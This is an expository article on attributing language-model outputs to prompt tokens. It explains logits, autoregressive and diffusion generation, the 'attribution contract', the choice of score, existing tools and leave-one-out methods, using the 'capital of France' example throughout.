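# Prompt-to-output attribution in language models: which words of the prompt explain the final answer

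## How a language model comes to answer "Paris"

Prompt-to-output attribution gives each part of a prompt a number for how much that part accounts for a language model's final answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the example of a model that answers "Paris" to the prompt "The capital of France is", where the question is how much "France" and "capital" each contributed. The same question has higher stakes when an engineer wants to know which passage of a source document led to a false sentence in a summary, or when a safety researcher wants to know which part of a prompt set off a harmful reply.

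Attribution comes from work on classifiers, which take one input and return one label. A language model builds its answer over many steps, and earlier steps affect later ones, so the meaning of an attribution score depends on how the model generates text.

### From words to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually get one token each, so a typical model splits the prompt into the five tokens "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is". Rarer words are split into pieces. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Data visualization empowers", which becomes four tokens because "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers".

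The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of learned numbers, in a table. GPT-2, the small model that Cho and colleagues use for teaching, adds a second vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from other positions into each position, and a small network transforms the result. By the last layer, the vector at "is" also carries information from "capital" and "France", and the model predicts the next token from that vector alone.

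The prediction starts as a set of raw scores called logits. For every token $y$ in its vocabulary the model has a learned vector $W_y$, and the logit is the product of that vector with the final vector $h$, that is, $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With invented numbers, the prediction after "The capital of France is" might look like this:

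| Next token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 9.78 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Lyon | 7.00 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Rome | 6.09 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| all other tokens together | – | 0.13 | −2.04 |

For "Paris", $e^{9.78}$ is about 17,700. The sum of these exponentials over all tokens is about 22,000, so the probability of "Paris" is 17,700 divided by 22,000, or 0.80. The last column is the natural logarithm of the probability, in units called nats. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and the further it falls below 0, the less likely the token.

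The three columns describe one prediction, but they do not always change together. If a change to the prompt raised every logit by 1, the probabilities would not change. If it raised only the logit of "Rome", the logit of "Paris" would stay at 9.78 but its probability would fall. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The difference of 2.78 between "Paris" and "Lyon" makes "Paris" about 16 times as likely. All the logits are divided by a setting called temperature before softmax is applied. At a temperature of 0.5 the difference doubles, and "Paris" becomes about 260 times as likely as "Lyon".

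With the probabilities in hand, the generating program either takes the likeliest token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

### Two ways of writing the answer

Most large language models are autoregressive, which means that they write from left to right, one token at a time. Each new token joins the input, and the model runs again. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

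$$p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

The generated prefix, $y_{<t}$, consists of the tokens the model has already written when it predicts $y_t$. Researchers prefer log-probabilities for scoring longer answers partly because logarithms turn the product of token probabilities into a sum.

Suppose the random draw after "The capital of France is" produces "the", one of the tokens in the bottom row of the table. The input is now "The capital of France is the", and the next four runs add "city", "of", "Paris" and a full stop. When the model predicts "Paris", its input holds eight tokens, five from the prompt and three that the model generated. All eight enter the calculation in the same way. An autoregressive model does not revise a token once it has written it.

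A masked diffusion model instead starts with an answer made up entirely of blanks. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe LLaDA, an early large model of this type with 8 billion parameters. In training, they replaced a random share of the tokens in a text with a placeholder, the mask, and the model learned to restore the originals. When they trained it to follow instructions, they left the prompt visible and masked only tokens of the response.

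Generation repeats one operation. The model takes in the prompt and the partly filled answer and predicts every masked position at once. In the variant that Nie and colleagues call low-confidence remasking, the procedure keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and masks the others again. On a schedule of three steps it masks about two thirds of the new predictions after the first step, half after the second and none after the third. A five-token answer could then develop as follows (the example is invented, and □ marks a masked position):

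| Stage | Prompt | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The capital of France is | □ □ □ □ □ |
| After step 1 | The capital of France is | □ □ □ Paris . |
| After step 2 | The capital of France is | □ city □ Paris . |
| After step 3 | The capital of France is | the city of Paris . |

The diffusion model produced the same sentence as the autoregressive model but generated the words in a different order. The autoregressive model generated "Paris" after "the city of". In the diffusion run, the model filled in "Paris" first, from the prompt and a row of blanks, and later filled in "city" with "Paris" already visible to its right. Each row between the start and the end is an intermediate state.

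When a diffusion language model fills several positions in one step, it predicts each token without using the others it is filling in. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, give the example "she sell", where the model fills both positions together and each word would have been fine with a different neighbour. Plain masked diffusion cannot correct this error because a revealed token stays fixed, but many newer systems can mask it again or overwrite it.

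Some diffusion models use no masks. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that starts from 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in about 12 passes on average. It produces roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single chip, and such speed is the main attraction of the diffusion approach. But autoregressive models still dominate, according to the report.

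### What an attribution score measures

An attribution score measures how much one feature of the input, usually a token, accounts for a chosen model quantity, such as the log-probability of "Paris". A simple way to compute one is to blank out a word and run the model again. Suppose the log-probability of "Paris" falls from −0.22 to −4.60 without "France", and to −1.61 without "capital". "France" then scores 4.38 nats and "capital" 1.39. Other methods use the model's gradients, or fit a simple linear model to its behaviour near the prompt, and can give different scores for the same five words.

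Attribution is a narrow kind of explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, defines it as splitting a single prediction into contributions from each feature, whereas explanation in general also includes examples, rules and concepts. The survey also separates attribution from causal analysis. Most attribution methods compare the input with a chosen reference, and without further assumptions the result does not establish what would happen if someone intervened on a feature.

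A score also leaves out what a word was for. An experiment on a similar prompt shows how much that can matter. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They looked inside the network for groups of features, meaning patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable concept, and suppressed one group at a time:

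- With the "Dallas" group suppressed, the model named the capitals of other states.
- With the "say a capital" group suppressed, it produced completions that were not capitals.
- When they replaced the "Texas" group with the "California" group, it answered "Sacramento".

If the France prompt works in a similar way, "capital" determines what kind of word comes next and "France" determines which one. The scores of 4.38 and 1.39 don't show these different roles. However, Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas example from their successes, and they found their method satisfying on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

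### Other explanations of the same answer

Someone who asks why the model answered "Paris" may want to know which training data taught it the fact. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish this problem from attribution to input features and attribution to internal components, though all three use similar techniques. Prompt attribution varies the prompt given to a fixed model, whereas training-data attribution examines how the model would differ, on the same prompt, if it had learned from other texts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, a diffusion model built to trace its output separately to input tokens, human-understandable concepts and training data.

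Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched 160 billion tokens of web text for the training passages behind an 8-billion-parameter model's factual answers. Their method was worse than word-matching search at finding passages that state the fact, but better at finding passages that made the answer more probable when the model was trained on them for one more step. Many of these passages never stated the fact and only reinforced common names or types of relation. The two sets of passages became more similar as model size increased.

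The search is even harder when many documents state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught each one. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, one standard method's recovery of the right documents fell from a share of about 0.9 to below 0.1. Much of the drop came from averaging over whole documents when only a few tokens contained the evidence, and correcting for this improved recovery greatly. Still, the web must state that Paris is the capital of France far more than fifty times, so the France example is probably among the harder cases for this kind of tracing.

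Attribution scores also don't show whether the answer is true. If the model had answered "Lyon", the same methods would have produced scores for "Lyon", and a high score for "France" would have helped explain the mistake. Such mistakes are common in practice. The 8-billion-parameter model that Chang and colleagues trained completed only 32.4% of their factual prompts correctly.

One could also ask the model why it answered "Paris". The reply is new text generated from a new prompt, and it may not match what drove the first answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested such explanations on ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. Each model classified a text, tried to change its own classification with as small an edit as possible, and then classified the edited text. The success rate rose by about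 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But when the researchers told the models to name the key evidence before editing, the edits came closer to what human annotators had marked and changed the classification less often, so an explanation that looks better to people can describe the model less accurately.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts a model's explanation of itself as faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs, and argues that such explanations do help. They are therefore useful evidence about behaviour, but still need checking against the behaviour itself. The experiments by Kalyvas and colleagues cover only two-way classification on older models, so their success rates may not carry over to current systems.

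"Why Paris?" is ambiguous even if we set aside training data, truth and self-explanation. It could mean which words of the prompt account for the answer, how the text already generated contributed, or at which step of generation the answer became fixed. These questions need different scores, and a score has a definite meaning only once someone has made five choices, which Nguyen calls an attribution contract.

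## Stating exactly what is to be explained

Nguyen, a researcher at the company Guide Labs, proposed the attribution contract so that people would write down these five choices before computing any scores. Their initials spell SCOPE:

- Score: the model quantity to explain. For "Paris" it could be the logit (9.78 in the earlier example), the probability (0.80) or the log-probability (−0.22).
- Conditioning: what stays fixed while the features change. If the model wrote "the city of" before "Paris", the analyst can keep those three words in place or let them change too. Conditioning also covers decisions inside the network. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the analyst has to decide whether an altered prompt should still go through the original selection.
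- Output: the piece of text to explain, which could be "Paris", the phrase "city of Paris" or the whole answer.
- Process: how the model generated the text, for example from left to right or by filling in masks.
- Eligible features: the features that may receive credit. These could be the five prompt tokens, only some of them, or the prompt together with text the model wrote earlier.

When the answer is the single word "Paris", nothing comes between the prompt and the answer, so only the five prompt tokens can receive credit. The main choice left is which score to explain. The previous section used the log-probability, which gave 4.38 nats for "France" and 1.39 nats for "capital".

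A contract specifies the question but not the method. Two analysts can agree on all five choices and still get different numbers because one blanks out words and the other uses gradients, in which case they disagree about the same question. If their contracts differ, both sets of numbers can be right because the analysts are answering different questions.

### Six common settings

There is more to decide when the model writes "the city of Paris." instead. Nguyen describes three settings for autoregressive models and three for diffusion models. The table applies them to this answer, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ to $y_5$ are the answer's five tokens, so $y_4$ is "Paris".

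The diffusion rows use a new run. Step 1 fills in "the" and the full stop, step 2 fills in "city" and "of", and step 3, the last, fills in "Paris". The state after step $k$ is $z_k$, and $z_0$ is a row of blanks. In the last row, $s(i)$ is the step that filled position $i$.

| Setting | Score | Held fixed | May receive credit | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | $\log p(y_4 \mid x, y_{<4})$ | No part of the text | The prompt and "the city of" | Which of the eight tokens before "Paris" account for it? |
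| Prompt-conditioned | $\log p(y_4 \mid x, y_{<4})$ | "the city of" | The prompt only | Once the model had written "the city of", which prompt words account for "Paris"? |
| Span-level | $\sum_{t=2}^{4} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | The words of the span, and "the" if it is not eligible | The prompt, and optionally "the" | What accounts for the phrase "city of Paris"? |
| State-level | $\log p(y_4 \mid x, z_2)$ | Which positions are masked | The prompt and the visible words of $z_2$ | What accounts for the prediction of "Paris" in this partly filled answer? |
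| Denoising-stage | $\log p(y_4 \mid x, z_k) - \log p(y_4 \mid x, z_{k-1})$ | The prompt | The denoising steps | Which step made "Paris" more likely? |
| Prompt-to-output | $\sum_{i=1}^{5} \log p(y_i \mid x, z_{s(i)-1})$ | The order in which positions were filled | The prompt only | Which prompt words account for the finished answer? |

The local next-token and prompt-conditioned settings use the same formula and differ only in whether "the city of", which the model wrote, can receive credit. Readers therefore cannot interpret a score from the formula alone. In the local setting, "city" may get a high score because it makes the name of a city likely. Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to mistake this effect of the model's own text for an effect of the prompt.

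In the diffusion run, suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40 at the fourth position when the whole answer is blank, 0.55 after step 1 and 0.95 after step 2. The log-probability rises from −0.92 to −0.60 and then to −0.05, so denoising-stage attribution assigns 0.32 nats to step 1 and 0.55 to step 2. State-level attribution applies to a single moment, such as the state after step 2, and divides credit for the prediction among the prompt and the visible words "the", "city", "of" and the full stop. Prompt-to-output attribution measures how much "France" contributed to the finished answer, which neither of the other methods shows.

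Prompt-to-output attribution also works for autoregressive models. The analyst takes the whole answer as the span and lets only the prompt receive credit.

### Choosing the score

The logit, log-probability and probability of "Paris" all describe how strongly the model favours it, but they respond differently to the same change. Their derivatives with respect to the logit are $1$, $1-p$ and $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "Paris". The log-probability changes less than the logit because it equals the logit minus the logarithm of the softmax sum, which also grows with the logit.

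| Score | Derivative with respect to the logit of "Paris" | At $p = 0.95$ | At $p = 0.50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability | $1-p$ | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Probability | $p(1-p)$ | 0.0475 | 0.25 |

At a probability of 0.95, raising the logit by 0.1 adds about 0.005 nats to the log-probability and half a percentage point to the probability. Gradient scores computed from either quantity can therefore be tiny for a confident answer, even if a prompt word strongly affects the logit.

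Larger changes show the same flattening. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap activity inside a network, notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. If the other logits stay the same, adding 2 raises a token's probability from 14% to 55%, or from 99% to 99.9%.

Log-probability measures changes in small probabilities well, but not changes near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a rise from 99% to 99.9999%, which adds only 0.01 nats to the log-probability although the total chance of all other tokens falls ten-thousandfold. The paper recommends log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which rise by 9.2 in this case.

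The raw logit does not flatten, but it ignores the competition. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to an input $x_i$ makes the difference visible:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial x_i} - \sum_v p_v \frac{\partial \ell_v}{\partial x_i}$$

The first term is the effect on the logit of "Paris". The second is the average effect on all logits, weighted by probability. If a prompt word raises every logit by the same amount, the two terms cancel and the word gets no credit. If the score is the raw logit, the word gets credit even though the prediction doesn't change.

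*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on image classifiers. An altered network added the same quantity to every logit, and that quantity depended strongly on one corner of an internal layer. The classifier's probabilities and the heatmaps based on them did not change, but the heatmaps based on logits were badly distorted. Log-odds avoid both problems because they change one for one with the token's own logit, and a shift shared by all logits cancels out.

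Whether the choice of score changes the order of the prompt words depends on the method. In the earlier example, blanking out "France" lowered the probability of "Paris" from 0.80 to 0.01, and blanking out "capital" lowered it to 0.20:

| Score | "France" | "capital" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability | 0.79 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| Fall in log-probability | 4.38 | 1.39 | 3.2 |
| Fall in log-odds | 5.98 | 2.77 | 2.2 |

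"France" comes first in every row because all three scores rise and fall with the probability. When an analyst removes one word at a time, the scores always rank the words in the same order. But the size of the gap between the two words varies a lot. A reader could conclude from the first row that they matter about equally, and from the second that "France" matters three times as much.

Gradient methods can change the order too. Nguyen tested this on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open mixture-of-experts model, with 120 prompts from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens and always took the likeliest next token. For each token of an answer, Nguyen ranked the prompt tokens with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from an empty reference input to the real prompt. Only the score changed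 between rankings:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. An overlap of 0.43 means that the two lists of the five most important prompt tokens share about two tokens on average.

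Log-probability and probability agree least, although one is the logarithm of the other, because $p$ changes along the path. At any single input, the gradient of the probability is $p$ times the gradient of the log-probability. The factor $p$ is the same for every prompt token, so both gradients rank the tokens in the same order. Near the empty input, $p$ is usually close to zero, so the probability score gives that part of the path almost no weight, while the log-probability can rise by several nats there. Prompt tokens that have their effect early on the path therefore rank higher under log-probability.

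Some of the disagreement may also come from numerical error. Nguyen found Integrated Gradients unstable on this model because the set of selected sub-networks changes abruptly along the integration path. Comparing the scores does not separate this error from the other cause of disagreement.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) had already reported a similar effect for internal components. In an experiment on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, measuring effects by probability gave more weight to the last token of the subject, which would be "France" here, than measuring them by logit difference. With one way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With another, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference.

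Different scores can also give similar explanations, depending on the model and the task. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) found this in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, where they altered sentences, phrases and words in prompts for summaries and question answering. Some scores based only on the output text gave results close to those based on log-probability. In these tasks, a few passages often contain nearly all the information needed for the answer, so most reasonable scores will probably identify them. The choice of score seems to matter most when ranking single tokens.

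A score need not be about "Paris" at all. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, apply one gradient method to three different scores. They measure how far a small change in the embedding of prompt token $t$ can move the model's final vector $h$ in a chosen direction $v$:

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_t}$$

The direction determines what the result explains:

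- With the learned vector for "Paris" as $v$, the influence concerns the logit of "Paris".
- With the direction in which $h$ most strongly affects the probabilities of all tokens together, it concerns the whole prediction.
- With the direction of $h$ itself, it concerns the model's confidence. Making $h$ longer multiplies all logits by the same factor, just as a lower temperature does.

The version for the whole prediction is useful when many continuations are acceptable. Liu and colleagues had a small LLaMA model translate Dante. For "mondo", the model strongly favoured "world", and the influence came mainly from "mondo" itself. For a phrase with no word-for-word equivalent, the model spread its probability over several phrasings. Choosing one of those words to explain would have been arbitrary, but the score for the whole prediction identified the relevant source phrase. All three influences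 are lengths and can't be negative, however, so they don't show whether a prompt word made "Paris" more or less likely.

Another possible score is the difference between "Paris" and a named alternative such as "Lyon". The question is then why the model answered "Paris" rather than "Lyon".

### Scoring an answer of several tokens

Attribution methods need a single number to explain, but a five-token answer has five probabilities, one per token. The usual solution is to add their logarithms, which gives the log-probability of the whole answer.

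To score "France", the analyst removes it, keeps the answer "the city of Paris." as it is, and calculates the sum again. With invented numbers:

| Answer token | Log-probability, full prompt | Without "France" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | −2.81 | −2.81 | 0 |
| city | −1.61 | −2.30 | 0.69 |
| of | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Paris | −0.05 | −3.91 | 3.86 |
| . | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Whole answer | −4.94 | −9.49 | 4.55 |

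"France" scores 4.55 nats for the whole answer, 3.86 of which come from "Paris". Measured in probability instead, "France" would score just 0.007, because the answer's probability falls from 0.7% to less than 0.01%. Longer answers have far smaller probabilities, so analysts usually use log-probability. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used summed log-probabilities to score more than 85,000 model decisions and 428,000 explanations of those decisions.

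Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide the sum by the number of tokens. This matters when comparing answers of different lengths. It makes no important difference for a single answer, because every prompt word's score is divided by the same number.

The sum depends on both the city the model names and how it words the answer. More than half of the −4.94 comes from "the", an unusual way to begin this answer. A prompt word that influences whether the answer starts with "the" could get a high score even if it has no effect on which city the model names. An analyst who cares only about the city should explain "Paris" alone.

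Effects on different parts of an answer can also cancel. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) scores parts of a model's prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, for the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The city scored 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These add up to −0.07, so if the three interests were scored together, the city would hardly seem to matter.

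### Re-scoring the answer or generating a new one

In the calculation above, the analyst changed the prompt, supplied the original answer, and measured how likely the model was to produce it. Alternatively, the analyst can have the model answer the changed prompt and compare the new answer with the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several ways to score this comparison, including the similarity of the two answers' embeddings and a second model's estimate of whether one answer implies the other.

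The two approaches can give very different results:

- Suppose that removing "of" from the prompt lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.80 to 0.50. Re-scoring gives "of" 0.47 nats. If the model always takes the likeliest token, it still answers "Paris", and the comparison of texts gives "of" nothing.
- Suppose that a different change makes the model write "It is Paris." in place of "the city of Paris." The original wording may have become very unlikely, so re-scoring gives a high score. A good measure of similarity would register almost no change.
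- If the model answers "Rome" once "France" is gone, an embedding-based comparison may treat the two answers as fairly similar because both are European capitals. Re-scoring registers the full loss of support for "Paris".

Re-scoring helps explain why the model produced this exact text, while generating new answers shows what a user would have read instead. In practice, the choice often depends on whether the analyst can access the model's probabilities, which re-scoring requires. Comparing generated texts also works with commercial models that return only text, but if the model draws its tokens at random, the analyst has to generate several answers to separate the effect of the prompt from chance.

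Re-scoring also keeps earlier answer tokens in place, even when the altered prompt would have led the model to write something else. For example, "Paris" is still scored after "the city of", even though the model might never have started that way without "France" in the prompt.

### What existing tools explain

Nguyen argues that many attribution tools are not really competitors, because they answer different questions. The table compares five of them.

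| Tool | Score | Output explained | What receives credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inseq | Probability by default, with many alternatives | Each generated token | The prompt and earlier generated tokens, in left-to-right models |
| Captum | Log-probability by default | The whole answer and each of its tokens | The prompt only |
| ContextCite | Log-odds of the response | The whole response or a chosen statement | Passages of a supplied context |
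| CAGE | Depends on the underlying method | Any chosen part of the answer | The prompt, partly by way of generated tokens |
| Jacobian Scopes | A logit, the whole prediction or confidence | The next token's prediction | All tokens before it |

*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) introduces a library of the same name for models that generate text. The library works through an answer one token at a time. For "Paris" in "the city of Paris.", it gives credit to all eight earlier tokens, which is the local next-token setting. In translation models, which process the source text separately, users can leave out the generated prefix. Inseq's *Step Functions* lists other possible scores, including the logit, the log-probability and the entropy, which measures how spread out the prediction is.

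Captum is a general library for explaining neural networks. Nguyen places it with Inseq in the local next-token setting, but Captum's code fits the prompt-conditioned setting better. The code adds the original answer tokens to the input one by one and varies only the prompt. Its gradient version computes scores for earlier answer tokens and then discards them. For whole answers, the result is a form of prompt-to-output attribution. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* offers probability as an alternative score.

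Scores from Inseq and Captum can look alike on screen without being comparable. By default, Inseq turns gradients into positive numbers and rescales them to add up to 1 for each generated token. Captum's scores can be negative and need not add up to 1. A score of 0.3 for "France" would mean a 30% share of the credit in Inseq. In Captum, when scoring log-probability by word removal, it would mean that removing "France" lowers the log-probability by 0.3 nats.

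*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains answers based on documents, and it separates the context, such as a news article, from the user's query. It removes random sets of sentences from the context, leaves the query in place and recomputes the probability of the original response each time. It then fits a linear model, whose weights are the attribution scores, to predict the log-odds of the response from the sentences present. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

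ContextCite would have nothing to score in "The capital of France is", because the prompt contains no separate context. If a user supplied an encyclopedia article and asked for the capital of France, ContextCite could show which sentences in the article led to "Paris", but it would not score the word "France" in the query. To explain one statement in a longer response, Cohen-Wang and colleagues replace the probability of the whole response with the probability of that statement, given the context, the query and the part of the response that precedes it.

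CAGE includes the prompt's influence on the answer through the generated text. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) first score how much each generated token depends on everything before it. They then pass the credit of generated tokens back to the prompt words that influenced them. The final scores cover only the prompt. Nguyen describes the earlier generated tokens as eligible in this method, which is true of the intermediate calculation. If the answer is just "Paris", there is no generated text to pass credit through, and CAGE reduces to ordinary attribution.

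These cases suggest that a tool's name is not enough to identify the contract, which also depends on the defaults and the final processing. Anyone who publishes scores should report both.

### What the contract leaves open

Nguyen leaves the choice of question to the purpose of the analysis. An engineer looking for the source of a false sentence in a summary might hold the rest of the summary fixed and assign credit only to the source document. A researcher investigating what triggered a harmful reply would more likely score the whole reply against the whole prompt. Both choices are reasonable, and the contract only makes the difference between them explicit.

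Nguyen acknowledges that the six settings are not a complete list. They fit models that generate text from left to right or fill in masks once. A model like DiffusionGemma, which starts from random tokens and keeps revising them, has no masked positions to hold fixed, so an analyst would have to adapt the state-level definition.

The experimental support is also narrow. All of Nguyen's measurements use Integrated Gradients, so they do not show how much the choice of score matters for other attribution methods. When words are removed one at a time, for example, their ranking is the same under probability and log-probability. The 120 prompts come from a set of 3,610 and led only to short answers. Most of the work concerns two models, OLMoE and the diffusion model Steerling-8B, which differ in size, design and training data as well as in how they generate text, so comparing them cannot establish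 that the generation process caused the differences in their scores.

Attribution scores can be inaccurate even when the contract is complete. Checking their accuracy requires a test that changes the eligible features and measures the same score specified in the contract.

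## Removing or replacing words in the prompt

The simplest way to score "France", as in the earlier examples, is to take it out of the prompt and re-score "Paris". Researchers call this leave-one-out when they take away one feature at a time. With log-probability as the score, word $i$ of the prompt $x$ receives

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

where $y$ is the answer and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without the word. "The capital of France is" needs six runs of the model, one on the full prompt and one for each of its five tokens. The analyst needs no access to the inside of the network.

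The formula leaves open what counts as a prompt "without" a word, and the scores depend on that choice.

### Four ways to take out a word

| Method | Altered prompt | What the score compares |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The capital of is | The full prompt with a shorter, ungrammatical one |
| Mask | The capital of □ is | Knowing the word with knowing only that some word stands there |
| Swap | The capital of Italy is | "France" with "Italy" |
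| Average | The capital of (each plausible word in turn) is | "France" with a typical word in that position |

Deletion is the simplest option and works with any model. But it moves every later token one place to the left and leaves "of is", which rarely occurs in real text, so part of the fall in the log-probability of "Paris" may come from the broken grammar. Deleting whole sentences damages grammar less but can still change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, whose tool ContextCite deletes sentences, give the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "He" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John.

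Masking keeps every other token in its place. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) points out that a mask still carries information, because it reveals that some input is hidden. In that paper's experiments, masking and deletion gave comparable results. Whether a mask works as intended depends on how the model was trained. Madsen and colleagues note that a masked diffusion model learns to treat the mask as an absence of information, because its training consists of filling in masked positions. Autoregressive models have no equivalent, so analysts often use padding tokens or a vector of zeros, which are unfamiliar inputs for these models.

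Replacing a word keeps the prompt natural, but the score only measures the word's effect relative to its replacement. In a prompt asking for the capital of France, replacing "France" with "Italy" changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", so "France" gets a high score. Replacing "capital" with "currency" also gives a high score, but replacing it with "largest city" gives a score close to zero because the answer is still "Paris". Both scores for "capital" are correct for the comparison they measure. Swaps are most useful when the analyst already has an alternative in mind, for example when checking whether a medical answer changes if the patient is a woman instead of a man.

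### Averaging a word out

An analyst who has no particular alternative in mind can average over all of them. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the score of a prompt token as

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(y \mid x_{i \to w})}$$

The sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and $x_{i \to w}$ is the prompt with $w$ in position $i$. The weight $p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability of $w$ in that position, given the rest of the prompt.

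An autoregressive model predicts each token only from the tokens to its left, so it does not give this weight directly. Shilpika and colleagues compute it with Bayes' rule. They multiply each candidate country's probability after "The capital of" by the probability that "is" follows the country, then divide each product by the sum of all the products.

Suppose "France" has a weight of 0.05, and "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 with "France" and 0.001 on average with the other words. The weighted average is $0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.001$, or about 0.046, so "France" scores $\log(0.90 / 0.046) = 2.97$ nats.

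The average always includes the original word, so the score cannot exceed $-\log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})$. For "France" this maximum is $-\log 0.05 = 3.00$. For "of", which the rest of the prompt makes almost certain, the weight might be 0.98 and the maximum 0.02. A predictable word therefore gets almost no credit, even if deleting it would disrupt the model's output. This fits the experiments, where the surrounding text allowed few alternatives for most tokens with scores near zero.

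Scores can also be negative, which means that other words in that position would on average have made the answer more likely. One test prompt began with the label "Passage:" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. A small Llama model gave a garbled reply containing "1997", and "age", the second half of "Passage", had a negative score. The model favoured "entence" in its place. When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model replied coherently that the answer was 1997.

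The method requires a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the five-token France prompt has 250,000 versions with one token replaced. Shilpika and colleagues suggest summing over only the most likely substitutes, but have not yet tested this. ReAgent, an earlier method, tries a limited number of plausible replacements, so its results depend on settings such as the number of trials.

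Shilpika and colleagues tested seven prompts on eight models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. On the six models that allowed a comparison, their score outperformed or came close to five other methods in most cases, but seven prompts are too few to rank the methods. The score has no settings to adjust, but it depends on the model's estimate of which substitutes are plausible.

### When two words work together

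Leave-one-out has another problem, whichever substitute the analyst uses. The following log-probabilities are invented and differ from those in the earlier examples. The analyst deletes "capital", "France" or both, and keeps the other three tokens.

| Words present | Log-probability of "Paris" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −9 | 0.0001 |
| "capital" only | −5 | 0.007 |
| "France" only | −6 | 0.002 |
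| Both | −0.1 | 0.90 |

Removing "France" from the full prompt lowers the log-probability from −0.1 to −5, so "France" scores 4.9. Removing only "capital" lowers it to −6, so "capital" scores 5.9. The two scores add up to 10.8, but removing both words lowers the log-probability to −9, a change of only 8.9.

The excess of 1.9 is the interaction between the words. On its own, "capital" adds 4 nats to the prompt with neither word, and "France" adds 3. If the words worked independently, the two together would add 7. They add 8.9, because a model that has both can identify one particular city. In a single formula, with $v$ for the log-probability of "Paris":

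$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{capital}) - v(\text{France}) + v(\text{neither}) = -0.1 + 5 + 6 - 9 = 1.9$$

Leave-one-out counts the interaction twice, since removing either word destroys it.

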